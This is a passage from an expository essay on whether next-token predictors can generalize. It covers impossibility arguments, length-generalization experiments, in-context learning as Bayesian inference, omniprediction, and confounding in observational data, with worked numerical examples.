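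Majumdar further argues that no finite test can decide whether a system has breadth under every possible distribution. The proof compares a distribution in which the system never fails with one in which it fails slightly more often than δ allows. These two cases are easy to tell apart. If δ is 5% and the system fails 6% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 tasks is only about 0.2%. Comparing failure rates of 4.999% and 5.001% instead would repair the proof, because no test of a fixed length can reliably distinguish them. But this is an ordinary limit of sampling, and a test on 1,000 tasks will still nearly always distinguish a failure rate of 3% from 7%.

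The final theorem uses Rice's theorem, the result that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. Majumdar infers that no program, including the AI system itself, can certify AGI correctly in every case. But Rice's theorem concerns programs that may run forever, and Majumdar's systems have a limited budget. If the set of tasks is finite and each run has a time limit, a certifier can run the system on every task.

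Anyone who calls a system general should still name the tasks, their distribution and the standard it is judged by. None of Majumdar's proofs depends on how the system learned, so they apply equally to a next-token predictor, any other system, or a person.

### The argument from non-ergodicity

Landgrebe and Smith make the more ambitious claim that AGI is mathematically impossible. They argue that people and their surroundings are complex systems that keep changing in ways no sample of past behaviour can represent. Their formal argument relies on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. For example, one molecule in a bottle of water at equilibrium spends equal time in equal parts of the bottle if followed for long enough. The molecules as a whole are also spread evenly through the bottle at any given moment.

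A gamble described by Peters illustrates the failure of ergodicity. In each round, a player's wealth grows by 50% or falls by 40%, depending on a fair coin flip. The average wealth across all players grows by 5% per round, but a typical player loses about 5% per round. If each player starts with $100, the average after 100 rounds is about $13,000, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents.

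Landgrebe and Smith write that even a very low training loss "provides no guarantee as to future performance" if the distribution in use differs from the training distribution. They add that human behaviour is non-ergodic, so nobody can sample it adequately and the two distributions will always differ.

Even if all of this is true, it shows only that reliable generalization isn't guaranteed. The spam filter's home and work distributions differ, but its error rate at home can't exceed 22% and may be as low as it was at work. To prove that generalization fails, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that the differences between past and future always affect the answers that matter.

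Non-ergodicity alone also doesn't make a process hard to learn. In the gamble, the coin and the two multipliers never change, so a learner that has watched enough rounds can estimate them and then predict the distribution of wealth at any later round. Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this objection and reply that such a simple example doesn't carry over to real complex systems, which they say lack recurring patterns. But then their argument depends on the lack of recurring patterns, which non-ergodicity doesn't imply.

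Learning doesn't always require a fixed distribution. The regret bound for a mixture of forecasters holds without one, provided that the learner sees each outcome, but the mixture predicts well only if at least one of its forecasters does. Landgrebe and Smith would presumably deny that any program could accurately forecast human behaviour as a whole.

They argue more broadly that computers can only run models, and that we have no adequate model of a complex system such as the human brain. They accept that partial models exist, and give language models' mostly correct syntax as an example. The dispute is therefore about how much a partial model can do. A good negotiator relies on a partial understanding of how people behave, without equations for the other side's brain. Whether a trained network can do the same has to be tested on each task.

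Landgrebe and Smith distrust the usual evidence about performance under distribution shift, because test questions often leak into training data. They cite an OpenAI audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, which found material flaws in 59.4% of the problems and signs that several models had memorised solutions. Memorisation raises scores without showing that a model can handle unfamiliar problems. However, some of the flaws lowered scores by causing correct solutions to be marked wrong.

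### Training on short inputs and testing on long ones

Experiments on length avoid the problem of leaked questions by training a model on short inputs and testing it on longer ones that follow the same rule. The model is in a position like the inspector's on Elm Street. Each input has a fixed correct answer, but the training data contain no long inputs. Theory doesn't guarantee that the model will get the long inputs right, so the result depends on the network's inductive bias.

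In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. For each task, they combined three model sizes with nine positional encodings, which represent each token's position in the sequence, and trained each of the 27 configurations five times. They counted a task as solved if at least one of these models scored above 90% at every tested size, on a scale where 0% means chance for most tasks.

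The transformers solved six of the 16 tasks by this generous standard. They could detect whether all or any of the bits in a string were 1, and whether most were. They also solved two tasks that depend on a few fixed positions, a task that requires finding an earlier occurrence of a symbol and retrieving what came next, and a bracket-matching task. They failed on binary addition, three other bracket tasks, chains of two or three retrievals, and all the graph tasks.

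Success often depended on the positional encoding. Transformers solved the single-retrieval task at greater lengths in only five of the 27 configurations, all with relative positional encodings. They solved the bracket task in one of five runs of a single configuration, which had no positional encoding. The best choice varied by task, so a developer who had tried only one might have concluded that transformers can't solve these tasks at greater lengths.

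Some of the failures were not caused by the shift. One task was parity, which means determining whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. In a separate experiment, with training and test inputs of the same size, the transformers got only 50% to 59% of their own training examples right on strings of eight bits. They learned to match brackets with limited nesting at every size they trained on, but this skill did not extend to much longer strings, so the bracket failure is evidence about distribution shift and the parity failure is not.

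#### Adding longer numbers

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) starts from a puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke. In the puzzle, a person has only added numbers below 57. Their past sums fit ordinary addition, but they also fit "quus", a made-up operation that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. The past sums therefore don't determine which operation the person meant by "plus".

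To test whether language models extend addition correctly, Barman and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on 50,000 sums with numbers of up to n digits, then tested them on slightly longer numbers. In some versions, they added mathematical features of each number to the input. In another, they marked each digit's position so that the model could line up the columns. The percentages are the share of sums for which the whole answer was correct.

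| Model and longest numbers in training | Help with numbers | Up to n digits | n+1 or n+2 digits | n+3 or n+4 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, n = 15 | None | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, n = 15 | Number features | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, n = 20 | None | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, n = 20 | Number features | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, n = 20 | Digit positions | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
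| Lucie-7B, n = 30 | None | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Lucie-7B, n = 30 | Number features | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |

Without markers for digit positions, the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B on addition fell from 94% to almost zero when the numbers were one or two digits longer than in training. Marking the positions raised the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B on numbers three or four digits longer from zero to 34%, although it gave the model no method for carrying. Barman and colleagues conclude that generalization in this test depends mostly on inductive bias. They also point out that the test combines the difficulty of adding long numbers with that of representing them.

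Kripke's puzzle can't explain the collapse. It applies equally to people, who have also done only finitely many sums, yet most people who can add five-digit numbers can add six-digit ones. The data permit a wrong extension, as the puzzle shows, but the evidence that these networks, trained in this way, produce one comes from the experiment.

#### Checking that every number is positive

Barman and colleagues also studied universal quantification. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch to state, after each number in a sequence, whether all the numbers so far were positive. The training sequences had up to 40 numbers, and the test sequences had up to 100. Accuracy collapsed on longer sequences. When they also trained the model to write out each step (the previous state, the number it read and the new state), it handled longer sequences before it failed.

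This task is nearly the same as checking whether every bit in a string is 1. Altabaa and colleagues trained transformers to do that on sizes up to 32, and the models still succeeded at 256. At least two design differences could explain the conflict. Barman and colleagues used one positional encoding and required an answer after every number, while Altabaa and colleagues searched 27 configurations and required a single answer. The collapse therefore probably reflects a particular design more than a general inability of transformers to learn "all" from short examples.

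#### Stating the rule in the prompt

A model doesn't have to infer the rule if the prompt states it. Barman and colleagues told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to answer the question about positive numbers by assuming that the statement is true, reading from left to right, and switching to "false" at the first counterexample. This improved accuracy on short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones.

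They also gave models a complete procedure for adding two numbers column by column and asked them to write down every intermediate state. As the numbers grew from five to 35 digits, the accuracy of Qwen3-32B fell from 90% to 39%, and that of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82% to zero. On five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right, but it wrote a correct sequence of steps for only 24 of those 90. It almost always correctly removed the digits it had finished with, but its carries were right only about half the time, no better than guessing the same value every time.

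These models date from 2024 and 2025, and Barman and colleagues had switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode, which lets it work through a problem before answering. Reasoning made a large difference in tests by Altabaa and colleagues. Without it, the five large language models tested reliably handled only two kinds of task at size 128: checking whether every item in a list had some property, and checking whether a graph contained a given link. With reasoning, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at that size, though not binary addition. Writing out intermediate steps can turn one long, unfamiliar problem into many short, familiar ones. But GPT-5 has also had extensive post-training, so its success doesn't show how far prediction alone would have got.

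## Inferring the task from context

The inspector in the previous section could only guess about Elm Street because nobody had checked any of its houses. A report on even a few of them would have helped a great deal. Solved examples in a prompt can help a language model in the same way, if they come from the regime it has to work in. The weights stay frozen, but a model trained on many regimes may infer from the examples which one it is in. This is the main reply to the claim that a pure predictor is limited to whatever its training favoured on average.

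### A weighted sum over regimes

Suppose the training distribution is a mixture in which regime r supplies a share w_r of the texts, its prior, and p_r is the distribution of texts within that regime. After a prompt s, the ideal prediction for the next token y is

$$q(y\mid s)=\sum_r P(r\mid s)\,p_r(y\mid s),\qquad P(r\mid s)=\frac{w_r\,p_r(s)}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j(s)}$$

The predictor with the lowest next-token loss averages the regimes' predictions, weighting each by the regime's probability given the prompt. The arithmetic is the same as in Solomonoff's mixture, with regimes in place of programs. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) explains that a network that trains well enough ends up close to this predictor without having to list the regimes or compute their probabilities explicitly.

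For example, suppose 1% of the quiz sheets in the training text are pranks, in which 80% of the answers are wrong, compared with 20% on the other sheets. A wrong answer is then four times as likely on a prank sheet, so each one in the prompt multiplies the odds of a prank by four. The odds start at 1 to 99. After three wrong answers they are 64 to 99, a probability of about 39%, and after four they are 256 to 99, or about 72%.

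| Wrong answers in the prompt | Probability of a prank sheet | Probability that the next answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 21% |
| 1 | 4% | 22% |
| 2 | 14% | 28% |
| 3 | 39% | 44% |
| 4 | 72% | 63% |
| 5 | 91% | 75% |

Rarity matters little here, because with evidence this strong, a regime that supplies one text in a million reaches even odds after ten examples.

Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, prove a general version for numerical prediction. They split the model's expected squared error into its distance from the ideal predictor and the error that even the ideal predictor makes. Part of the ideal predictor's error comes from not knowing the type of task. After k examples, this part is at most

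$$5B^2\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,e^{-Dk/2}+(T-1)\,e^{-Ck}\right)$$

where α is the prior of the true type, T is the number of types, B bounds the size of the correct answers, D measures how strongly an average example favours the true type over its closest rival, and C also depends on how noisy that evidence is. For a prior of 0.01, the factor (1 − α)/α is 99, but the exponentials soon outweigh it. What remains is the difficulty of the particular task, such as estimating the slope of a line from k noisy points. Wakayama and Suzuki trained a small transformer on a mixture of linear and nonlinear problems. Its error stayed close to that of the ideal predictor, and after a few examples it approached that of a predictor that knew the type in advance.

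The bound requires D to be above zero. If two types of task produce the same examples, no number of examples will be enough to tell them apart. The earlier limit for rare regimes still applies, so a model may recognise a rare regime and yet predict badly within it.

If a regime has a prior of zero, its term w_r p_r(s) is zero whatever the prompt contains, so more examples can't raise its probability. Genewein and colleagues conclude that prompting may fail when a task requires behaviour unlike that of any predictor in the training mixture.

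The exact task need not have appeared in training, though. A network trained on coins with biases across the full range can predict a coin that lands heads 31.4% of the time, even if no training coin had exactly that bias. Similarly, if the training text includes many groups with their own slang, "a group that replaces a common word with an invented one" can have a positive prior. That description covers the forum that writes "brimble" for "because", even though "brimble" never occurred in training. Genewein and colleagues concede that it is hard to say which tasks are substantially new to a frontier model, because nobody has an explicit description of its training distribution.

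### When the text leaves out what matters

The formula gives the best prediction from the text, but people don't write from text alone. A doctor who writes "the patient should take" is thinking of a particular patient, with particular kidneys and allergies. In *When Is Next-Token Prediction Useful?*, Corielli (2026) separates three distributions that are easy to confuse:

- The full conditional process gives the probability of the next token given both the text so far and the circumstances behind it, such as facts, intentions and the writer's task.
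- The text-only marginal averages the full process over all the circumstances that are compatible with the text, weighted by how probable the text makes them.
- The learned model is what training on a finite collection of documents actually produces.

More data and better training can bring the learned model closer to the text-only marginal, but they can't close the gap between that marginal and the full process, because the missing circumstances aren't in the text. Corielli's condition for useful prediction is that the text is locally sufficient, meaning that also knowing the circumstances wouldn't improve the prediction of the next token. Formally, the mutual information between the next token and the circumstances, given the text, is zero or close to it. A text can be locally sufficient because it identifies the circumstances that matter, as when the doctor's note lists the allergies and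 kidney function, or because the circumstances make no difference, as after "seven times eight is".

A companion paper, Corielli's *The Need for an External Observer* (2026), considers a sequence of 0s and 1s that comes either from a regime that strictly alternates or from a fair coin. To simplify the example, suppose that the regime never changes and that both regimes are equally likely at the start. The coin happens to produce 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. Those four changes are 16 times more likely under the alternating regime, so the ideal predictor assigns that regime a probability of 94%. It therefore assigns a 97% probability to the next symbol being 1, although the true probability is 50%.

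Corielli calls this false authority and attributes it to the lost information, since the predictor's inference is correct. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's outputs more random, doesn't restore that information and causes more errors when the sequence does alternate. But the predictor isn't overconfident on average, because 97% of all sequences that begin this way continue with a 1. A person who saw only those five digits should make the same prediction.

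Extra evidence helps only if it is strong enough. Suppose the prompt also contains a report of which regime is active, and such reports are right 90% of the time. If the report indicates the coin, the odds of the alternating regime fall from 16 to 1 to about 1.8 to 1, so the alternating regime is still more likely. Corielli shows that the report reverses the odds only when its reliability exceeds the probability of the wrong regime given the text alone, here 94%. The model must also have learned to treat such reports as evidence.

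A prompt can also be too coarse to describe the task. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a patient who reports pain on a ten-point scale. If the true severity lies anywhere between 0 and 1, each point on the scale covers a range of 0.1, and the best the model can do is aim for the middle of that range. If the right treatment intensity varies around the true severity with a standard deviation of σ, the expected excess loss is at least 1/(2400σ²) nats, or about 0.04 nats when σ is 0.1, however much training data the model has.

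Mguni and colleagues generalise this into a theorem that prompted models can't solve every family of tasks, because a prompt with limited information can't distinguish an unlimited number of tasks. The theorem is correct, but the limit comes from the prompt rather than the training. A doctor given only the number would face the same minimum loss, which the patient could lower by writing a paragraph or sending a photograph.

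Worked examples also can't convey every task. Genewein and colleagues trained networks to predict flips of coins with random biases, then looked for a prompt that would make them predict optimally when each new sequence came from one of two coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. They found none, even when the optimised prompt could contain vectors that don't correspond to any token. Adjusting the weights did work. Coin flips narrow the plausible biases to a range around one value, so they can't convey "20% or 80%, but nothing in between". A person can say this in a few words of English, but a model can use those words only if it has learned what they imply.

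### Tasks outside the training mixture

*A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) points out that most theory about in-context learning assumes that the new tasks a model is given after training come from the same distribution as its training tasks. Researchers who drop this assumption mostly study regression, where they can control exactly how the tasks differ.

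Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, derived an exact formula for the error of a simplified attention layer in the limit of very large problems. Imagine that each task is a town where a house's price is a weighted sum of features such as floor area and distance from the station. The weights differ from town to town, and the prompt lists some houses with their prices. The formula includes an error term for misalignment between the training towns and the test towns:

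$$e_{\text{misalign}}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} t_i\,\kappa_i$$

The weights can vary in d directions, t_i is how much the test tasks vary along direction i, and κ_i is a penalty that depends on training. The penalty is smallest along the directions in which the training tasks varied most. If the training towns differed a lot in the value of floor area but hardly at all in the value of being near the station, the model learns to infer the value of floor area from the examples and largely ignore the value of being near the station. It will do badly in a town where everyone commutes by train.

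Letey and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer, for which the formula isn't exact. Across many test distributions, the misalignment term had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the transformer's error, compared with 0.39 for a standard similarity measure.

Adding more training tasks could increase the error when the test tasks lay along directions that were weak in training, presumably because the model became more certain that those directions didn't matter. With few training tasks, the simplified model sometimes did better when training concentrated on the strongest directions than when the training tasks matched the test tasks. These results are for linear regression, and nobody can yet measure t_i or κ_i for the tasks people give to language models.

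The inputs can also change while the tasks stay the same. Deng, Lin and colleagues studied this in a single attention layer in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (2026). Their problem amounts to a lookup in which the prompt pairs each of several symbols with a number and then repeats one symbol, and the model has to return that symbol's number. Each symbol is a vector, and the layer predicts an average of the numbers, weighted by the attention it gives each symbol.

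After training on one set of symbols, the layer still works if their vectors change slightly. But if the new vectors are at right angles to all the old ones, it gives every symbol equal attention and returns the average of the numbers, whichever symbol the question asks about. The same failure can occur when the new vectors lie in the same space as the old ones, if the vector for the symbol being asked about points in the average direction of the training vectors. So the distance between the two spaces isn't enough to predict the error.

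A layer that compared each symbol's vector with the query's would work for any set of symbols whose vectors are at right angles to one another, and it would fit the training data equally well. Gradient descent instead builds the comparison only along the directions that appear in training, so in this case its inductive bias favours the narrow solution. In tests on real text, Deng and colleagues also found that the error of a BERT model trained on fiction rose as passages from three of four other genres became less similar to fiction. Those tests trained BERT as a classifier, so they are evidence about distribution shift in general more than about learning from a prompt.

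### Evidence for a general procedure

Some networks do better on tasks outside the training mixture than the ideal predictor would. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on linear tasks with ten weights. The weights of each task formed a vector of length one, and every training vector lay within some angle of a fixed vector. The test vectors could point in any direction, and each prompt contained 50 examples.

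When the training angle was below about 120°, the transformers did well only on the kind of arrow they had trained on. Above that angle, they did about equally well in every direction, including almost directly opposite the fixed arrow. The ideal predictor for the same training mixture gives the excluded arrows a prior of zero, so it can only choose the closest arrow with a nonzero prior. The transformers did better on the excluded arrows because they did not match this predictor. Their examples had no noise, so prompts from the excluded region had zero probability in training, as the opening "abaa" did, and the network's inductive bias happened to favour the general answer.

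This is the best evidence that a predictor can learn a procedure that works beyond its training mixture, but the extrapolation is more modest than the angle suggests. In ten dimensions, about 94% of all arrows lie within 120° of a given arrow, and each of the others points exactly opposite to one that could appear in training. Goddard and colleagues did see some improvement over the ideal predictor from an angle of 45°, which covers less than 1% of arrows, though performance there fell well short of full generality. Every test task was also linear, like the training tasks. They found similar transitions in nonlinear regression, but a network that learns to fit every linear function has not necessarily learned to fit nonlinear ones.

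*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes the two kinds of solution that networks learn in such experiments. One allows only the training tasks, and the other allows any task from the wider family, so even the general solution assumes that the task belongs to that family. The general solution also needs more evidence, because it has to distinguish among more possibilities. Goddard and colleagues found that their specialised transformers beat ordinary least squares, the standard general method, when the prompt contained few examples. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares ideal predictors for sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. A predictor given the 128 training tasks came close to its best performance after about 100 symbols, while one that had to estimate the pattern from scratch took about 10,000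 symbols to do comparably well.

It is harder to establish whether large language models have general procedures of this kind. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reviews 186 papers on models that process tables, graphs and other structured data. In one experiment it covers, Fatemi and co-authors kept the graph, the question and the model the same and changed only how they wrote the graph as text. Accuracy varied by between 4.8 and 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. A general procedure for graphs would give the same answer however the graph was written. The review also cites work by Bordt and co-authors showing that some good few-shot results on tables can't be distinguished from memorisation of the benchmark. These experiments used older models, so they don't show how large the effect is now, but they show why a correct few-shot answer doesn't establish that a model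 learned the task from the prompt.

Whether a model learns to infer tasks from context can depend on its training mixture. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) compares models on six small tasks, such as reversing a string or finding the largest number. Training on sequences generated by self-play improved performance on all six. A model trained on sentences from random grammars recalled associations well but did poorly on the other tasks. Training on the output of random programs, the mixture closest to Solomonoff's, produced little in-context learning. A mixture that covers every computable task in theory can evidently work poorly for a network of limited size and training.

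Developers can also train a model to adapt its expectations about tasks. In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) placed several related datasets in the prompt before the one to be predicted, so that the model could infer what kind of task to expect. On test problems that included kinds of task outside the training range, the model matched ideal predictors that were given the correct prior.

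With in-context learning, a frozen predictor does not have to treat every user like the average writer of its training text. It can handle a kind of text that made up only one in a million training texts, if the prompt identifies that kind and the model learned to predict it well. Its performance still depends on which kinds of task the training data contained and how widely they varied. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly describes in-context learning as efficient on familiar families of tasks but limited by the assumptions of the pretraining mixture. Goddard and colleagues' transformers show that a network can sometimes go beyond those assumptions. Nobody can yet predict from the training loss when a language model will do this, so a user who relies on it has to test the model on the task in question.

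## One predictor and many goals

Even when a model infers the right task from its prompt, its users may have opposite goals. Step 5 of the argument is that prediction can't serve everyone because goals vary in this way. That doesn't follow if the predictor gives correct probabilities for outcomes that users' decisions don't affect, because each user can apply their own decision rule to the same probabilities. The step is stronger when a decision changes the outcome, since the probabilities in the data may then be the wrong ones to use.

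### One probability, several decisions

Suppose a patient has an illness with probability p, and a doctor can treat or wait. Treating a healthy patient costs a, and missing an ill one costs b. The expected cost is (1 − p)a for treating and pb for waiting, so treating is better if

$$p > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

Suppose the predicted probability of disease, p, is 0.2. A doctor who considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm has a threshold of 0.1 and treats, while one who considers them equally bad has a threshold of 0.5 and waits. Both use the same prediction, and the predictor needs no information about either doctor. With more than two actions, the user calculates the expected utility of each in the same way.

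A predictor that serves many goals has to output probabilities, since a single best guess loses information that some users need. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an outcome that is 0 with probability 0.4 and otherwise equally likely to be anywhere between 0.8 and 1. If the penalty is squared error, the best guess is the mean, 0.54. If it is absolute error, the best guess is the median, about 0.83. Neither number determines the other, but anyone with the full distribution can calculate both. Cross-entropy rewards a model for getting the full distribution right, so in this respect it suits many goals better than training for one particular goal would.

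Probabilities can be useful without being perfect. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, considers a person who loses 1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 3 by going without one on a rainy day. For this person, carrying an umbrella is better when the probability of rain is above 0.25. If the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast and likewise for every other value, then no other forecast threshold gives a lower total loss.

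Calibration alone is a weak requirement, though. If it rains on 30 days out of 100, a forecaster who announces 30% every day is calibrated. The person carries an umbrella every day and loses 70, one for each dry day. A second forecaster, also calibrated, announces 10% on 50 of the days and 50% on the other 50. The person now leaves the umbrella at home on the 10% days and loses 15, three for each of the five rainy days. On the 50% days, the person carries it and loses 25, one for each dry day, which brings the total loss to 40.

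A language model's probabilities also concern words, while the doctor needs the probability of an illness, and the two can differ widely. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers with ten large US datasets on subjects such as health, income and crime. For example, they asked whether a person of a given age had ever used marijuana, and compared the distribution of answers with survey results. The models of the time did poorly overall. People rarely write about a condition in proportion to how common it is, so a good predictor of text needn't reproduce real-world frequencies unless the prompt makes clear that the answer should match them.

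### Learning a predictor before anyone states a goal

Nobody can learn exact probabilities from a finite sample in general, so Gopalan and colleagues ask for something weaker. They fix a set C of rival rules, such as all small decision trees, and a set of losses. A predictor f is an omnipredictor if, for every loss ℓ in that set, there is a decision rule k that uses only the predicted probability and satisfies

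$$\text{loss}_\ell(k \circ f) \;\le\; \min_{c \in C}\, \text{loss}_\ell(c) + \delta$$

The best rival can differ for each loss, but f stays the same and only k changes. The true probabilities satisfy this with δ = 0 for any losses and rivals.

Standard methods of estimating probabilities may not suit every goal. Suppose the probability of an illness is x/(x + y), where x and y are two measurements. The patients whose probability exceeds a threshold lie on one side of a straight line through the origin, whose slope depends on the threshold. Logistic regression, a common method, gives each patient a score that rises in one fixed direction. Changing the cut-off on that score shifts its boundary line but doesn't change the slope, so one such score can't be the best for every way of weighing missed illnesses against false alarms.

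Gopalan and colleagues get the guarantee from multicalibration, an idea from research on fairness. *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2023) informally describes it as requiring predictions to be right on average even among people who receive the same prediction and belong to the same group, for any one of many overlapping groups. The version in *Omnipredictors* puts patients with the same predicted probability in one class. Within each class, the covariance between any rule in C and actual illness may be no more than a small number α.

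The proof covers losses that are convex in the action, meaning that a constant action has no greater average loss than a varying one with the same average. Take the class with a predicted probability of 0.2 and any rival rule in C.

1. Replace the rival's actions towards the ill patients by their average, and do the same for the healthy ones. By convexity, this can't increase the expected loss.
2. Multicalibration makes the two averages nearly equal, so using one action for the whole class adds little. Over all classes, this adds at most 2αB, where B limits how fast the loss changes with the action.
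3. The best single action for a class in which 20% are ill is the one that the decision rule picks for a probability of 0.2. So the rival can't beat the decision rule by more than 2αB.

The guarantee depends on the choice of rivals. Gopalan and colleagues show this with an example that amounts to tossing three fair coins, where the right answer is "yes" if the number of heads is even. No weighted sum of the three results correlates with the answer. A predictor that always gives 1/2 is therefore perfectly multicalibrated for weighted sums, and any decision based on it is wrong half the time. But the rule "yes if there are at least two heads" is wrong only a quarter of the time. It wasn't among the rivals because it is a weighted sum with a cut-off. Adding such rules to C would restore the guarantee but make the learning problem harder.

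Guarantees are weaker for small groups, as they were for rare regimes earlier. For a group with share w of the population, the error bound is proportional to α/w.

Later work has reduced the data omniprediction needs and widened the range of goals it can serve. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2025) proves that multicalibration is strictly harder to achieve than omniprediction, so methods that rely on it need more data than necessary, and gives a more direct algorithm. *Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints* (Bechavod, Lu and Roth, 2025) proves worst-case guarantees for many decision makers who receive the same sequence of predictions but each have their own utility function and constraints. These results show that a learner can serve a wide range of goals without knowing in advance which ones its users will have,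 but they don't show that language models are omnipredictors, because the algorithms differ from next-token training.

### Playing against an opponent

Sometimes someone who wants the predictor to fail chooses the outcomes. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* studies a player who, in each round, receives a model's prediction of the next state and chooses an action. The player's regret is the average payoff of the best fixed action in hindsight minus the player's own average payoff. If the states come from the training distribution and the model has learned it perfectly, a player who always takes the action with the highest expected payoff has an expected regret of zero or less.

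An opponent can break this guarantee. Suppose the player wins a point for guessing the next bit, and the model always gives 1 a probability of 1/3, so the player always guesses 0. If the opponent plays only 1s, the player never wins a point, while always guessing 1 would have won every round. More generally, an opponent who can compute the player's guesses in advance can play the opposite bit each time, as in Putnam's construction. The player then never wins, but some fixed guess is right at least half the time, so the player's regret is at least 1/2.

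The remedy is a second predictor that counts how often each state has occurred so far. The player uses the original model until its regret becomes implausibly high for data from the training distribution, then switches permanently to the second predictor. The player also randomises its actions slightly so that the opponent can't know each one in advance. As the game gets longer, average regret approaches zero whatever the opponent does. The change hardly affects the original predictions. With two actions, 1,000 rounds and one setting of the method, the total variation distance between the old and new models is at most two in a million.

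This remedy can fail if the model's context covers only a limited number of recent states. Two sources can produce the same short stretches but almost always differ in what comes next, and a model limited to short stretches can't distinguish them. For one such source, every model whose context covers half the game either differs from the original by more than 1/24 in total variation distance or has a regret above 1/24 against some opponent. A longer context solves the problem.

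The basic method requires known payoffs because it tracks regret. For yes-or-no outcomes, the paper extends it to unknown goals by checking regret on a fine grid of decision thresholds like the doctor's. Any goal with bounded payoffs is close to a combination of such thresholds. The same decomposition doesn't work for four or more outcomes.

In all these games, the player learns after each round what the other actions would have earned, but a doctor who treats a patient never finds out what would have happened without the treatment.

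### When the decision changes the outcome

A hospital has records of 2,000 patients with the same disease. The records show who received a drug and who died, but not how severe each case was. Doctors mostly gave the drug to patients with severe cases.

| | Mild cases | Severe cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 80 deaths among 800 (10%) | 100 deaths among 200 (50%) | 180 deaths among 1,000 (18%) |
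| Treated | 10 deaths among 200 (5%) | 320 deaths among 800 (40%) | 330 deaths among 1,000 (33%) |

The drug helps both groups. But a model trained on the records has only the last column to learn from, and it correctly learns that 33% of treated patients die, compared with 18% of untreated ones. If the hospital responds to this accurate prediction by stopping the drug, the death rate will rise from 25.5% under the doctors' old practice to 30%, since half of all patients are severe cases. If it treats everyone, the rate will fall to 22.5%.

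To decide whether to give a patient the drug, the hospital needs the probability of death if it does, whatever the doctors would have chosen. Researchers write this as P(death | do(treat)), and here it is 22.5%. The records give P(death | treated), which is higher, at 33%, because treated patients are more likely to be severe cases. Severity is a confounder, a variable that influences both the treatment and the outcome. An insurer predicting deaths among treated patients under doctors' current practice should use 33%. The same figure can mislead the hospital, and adjusting the doctor's threshold will not fix the problem.

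More records of the same kind won't help. A second hospital's records could look exactly like the first's even if its doctors tossed a coin to decide who gets the drug, and the drug really did raise the death rate from 18% to 33%. The same predictor would be ideal for both hospitals, even though the first should treat everyone and the second should treat no one.

This is a small case of the causal hierarchy theorem, which Elias Bareinboim and his co-authors proved. Plečko and colleagues describe three layers of knowledge: what we see, what happens when we intervene, and what would have happened if things had been different. According to the theorem, knowledge of the first layer doesn't determine the other two without causal assumptions. If the first hospital recorded severity, it could average the death rates of treated mild and treated severe cases and get 22.5%. But this assumes that no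 other unrecorded factor affects both the doctors' choice and the patients' survival, and the records can't confirm that.

Even a perfect experiment is not enough to answer questions at the third layer. If 22.5% of patients die with the drug and 30% die without it, the drug may save 7.5% of patients and harm nobody, or it may save 30% and kill 22.5%. Both produce the same two death rates, and nobody can observe the same patient with and without the drug.

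### What the missing outcomes allow

The economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski (2025) treat this as a problem of missing data in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. They start by asking what the data imply without any assumptions about the outcomes nobody saw. In the first hospital, half of the patients got the drug and 33% of them died, which contributes 16.5 percentage points to the death rate if everyone is treated. The other half might all have survived with the drug, or all have died, so the death rate if everyone is treated lies between 16.5% and 66.5%. By the same reasoning, the death rate if no one is treated lies between 9% and 59%.

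Each range is 50 points wide because half of the outcomes are missing, and it would stay that wide even with a million patients. Only a different kind of data or an assumption can narrow it. One common assumption is that outcomes are missing at random, which here means that the untreated patients would have fared like the treated ones if they had received the drug. This assumption gives exact answers of 33% and 18%, which are right for the second hospital and wrong for the first.

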